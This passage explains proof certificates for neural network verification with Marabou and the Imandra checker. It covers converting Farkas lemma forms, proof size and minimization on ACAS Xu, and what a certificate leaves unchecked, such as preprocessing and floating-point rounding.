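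The Imandra checker uses a different form of the Farkas lemma from Marabou, so its developers also had to prove that they can convert one into the other. The inactive leaf from the example shows the idea. Marabou supplies only the multiplier for E3. The second form also includes the bounds, each written as an expression that cannot be negative:

(f₁ + f₂ − y) + (0 − f₁) + (1 − f₂) + (y − 1.2) = −0.2

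The first bracket equals 0, and the other three are at least 0 because of the bounds on f₁, f₂ and y, so their sum should be at least 0. But all the variables cancel and leave −0.2. The multipliers for the bounds follow from the signs in Marabou's equation, so Marabou's proof contains enough information to construct this one.

### Shorter proofs

The 113 ACAS Xu certificates averaged about 13,000 leaves each, for networks with only 300 ReLUs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that proof size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. No general method is likely to remove this problem. Isac and colleagues note that guaranteeing short proofs for every UNSAT query would imply that NP equals coNP, and whether it does is a major open question in the theory of computation.

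Individual proofs can still become shorter. For the same query, the bound-tightening argument from the section on Reluplex gives a certificate with no splits. Its four lemmas are f₁ ≤ 1, f₂ ≤ 1, b₁ ≥ 0.2 and b₂ ≥ 0.2. At the only leaf, E1 + E2 gives −b₁ − b₂ = 0, but the left side is at most −0.4. The version with one split had two lemmas and two leaves, so the saving here is small. In a large tree, though, a split near the root can double the size of everything below it, so a few extra lemmas there can replace thousands of leaves.

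Other lemmas are unnecessary. In the version with one split, Marabou might also have recorded f₁ ≤ 1 at the root, and the checker would have to verify it even though neither leaf uses it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* describes how to find and remove steps like this. Ladner and colleagues call requiring proofs a longer-term goal for the competition, and smaller proofs would make that easier.

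### What a certificate leaves unchecked

A certificate proves that one set of constraints has no solution. Someone still has to confirm that these constraints describe the right network and property. For example, if a user compares the unscaled output of an ACAS Xu network with property 1's limit of 1500, Marabou can produce a valid certificate for the wrong property.

The proof check also doesn't cover Marabou's preprocessor. In the version that Isac and colleagues tested, the preprocessor simplified the query before proof recording began. The certificate therefore starts from the simplified query, and checking it would not reveal a mistake in merging two variables or removing a ReLU. Nor does the proof cover the program that reads the network file, which also runs before recording begins.

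The proof also concerns real numbers, while the deployed network rounds its results, so an exact checker would not detect a violation caused by rounding. In some cases, though, a certificate shows how much rounding error the property can tolerate. In the one-split example, both leaves would still give a contradiction if the required output were anything above 1 instead of 1.2. The exact output is therefore always at least 0.2 below the limit, and the property holds on any device whose output differs from the exact one by less than 0.2.
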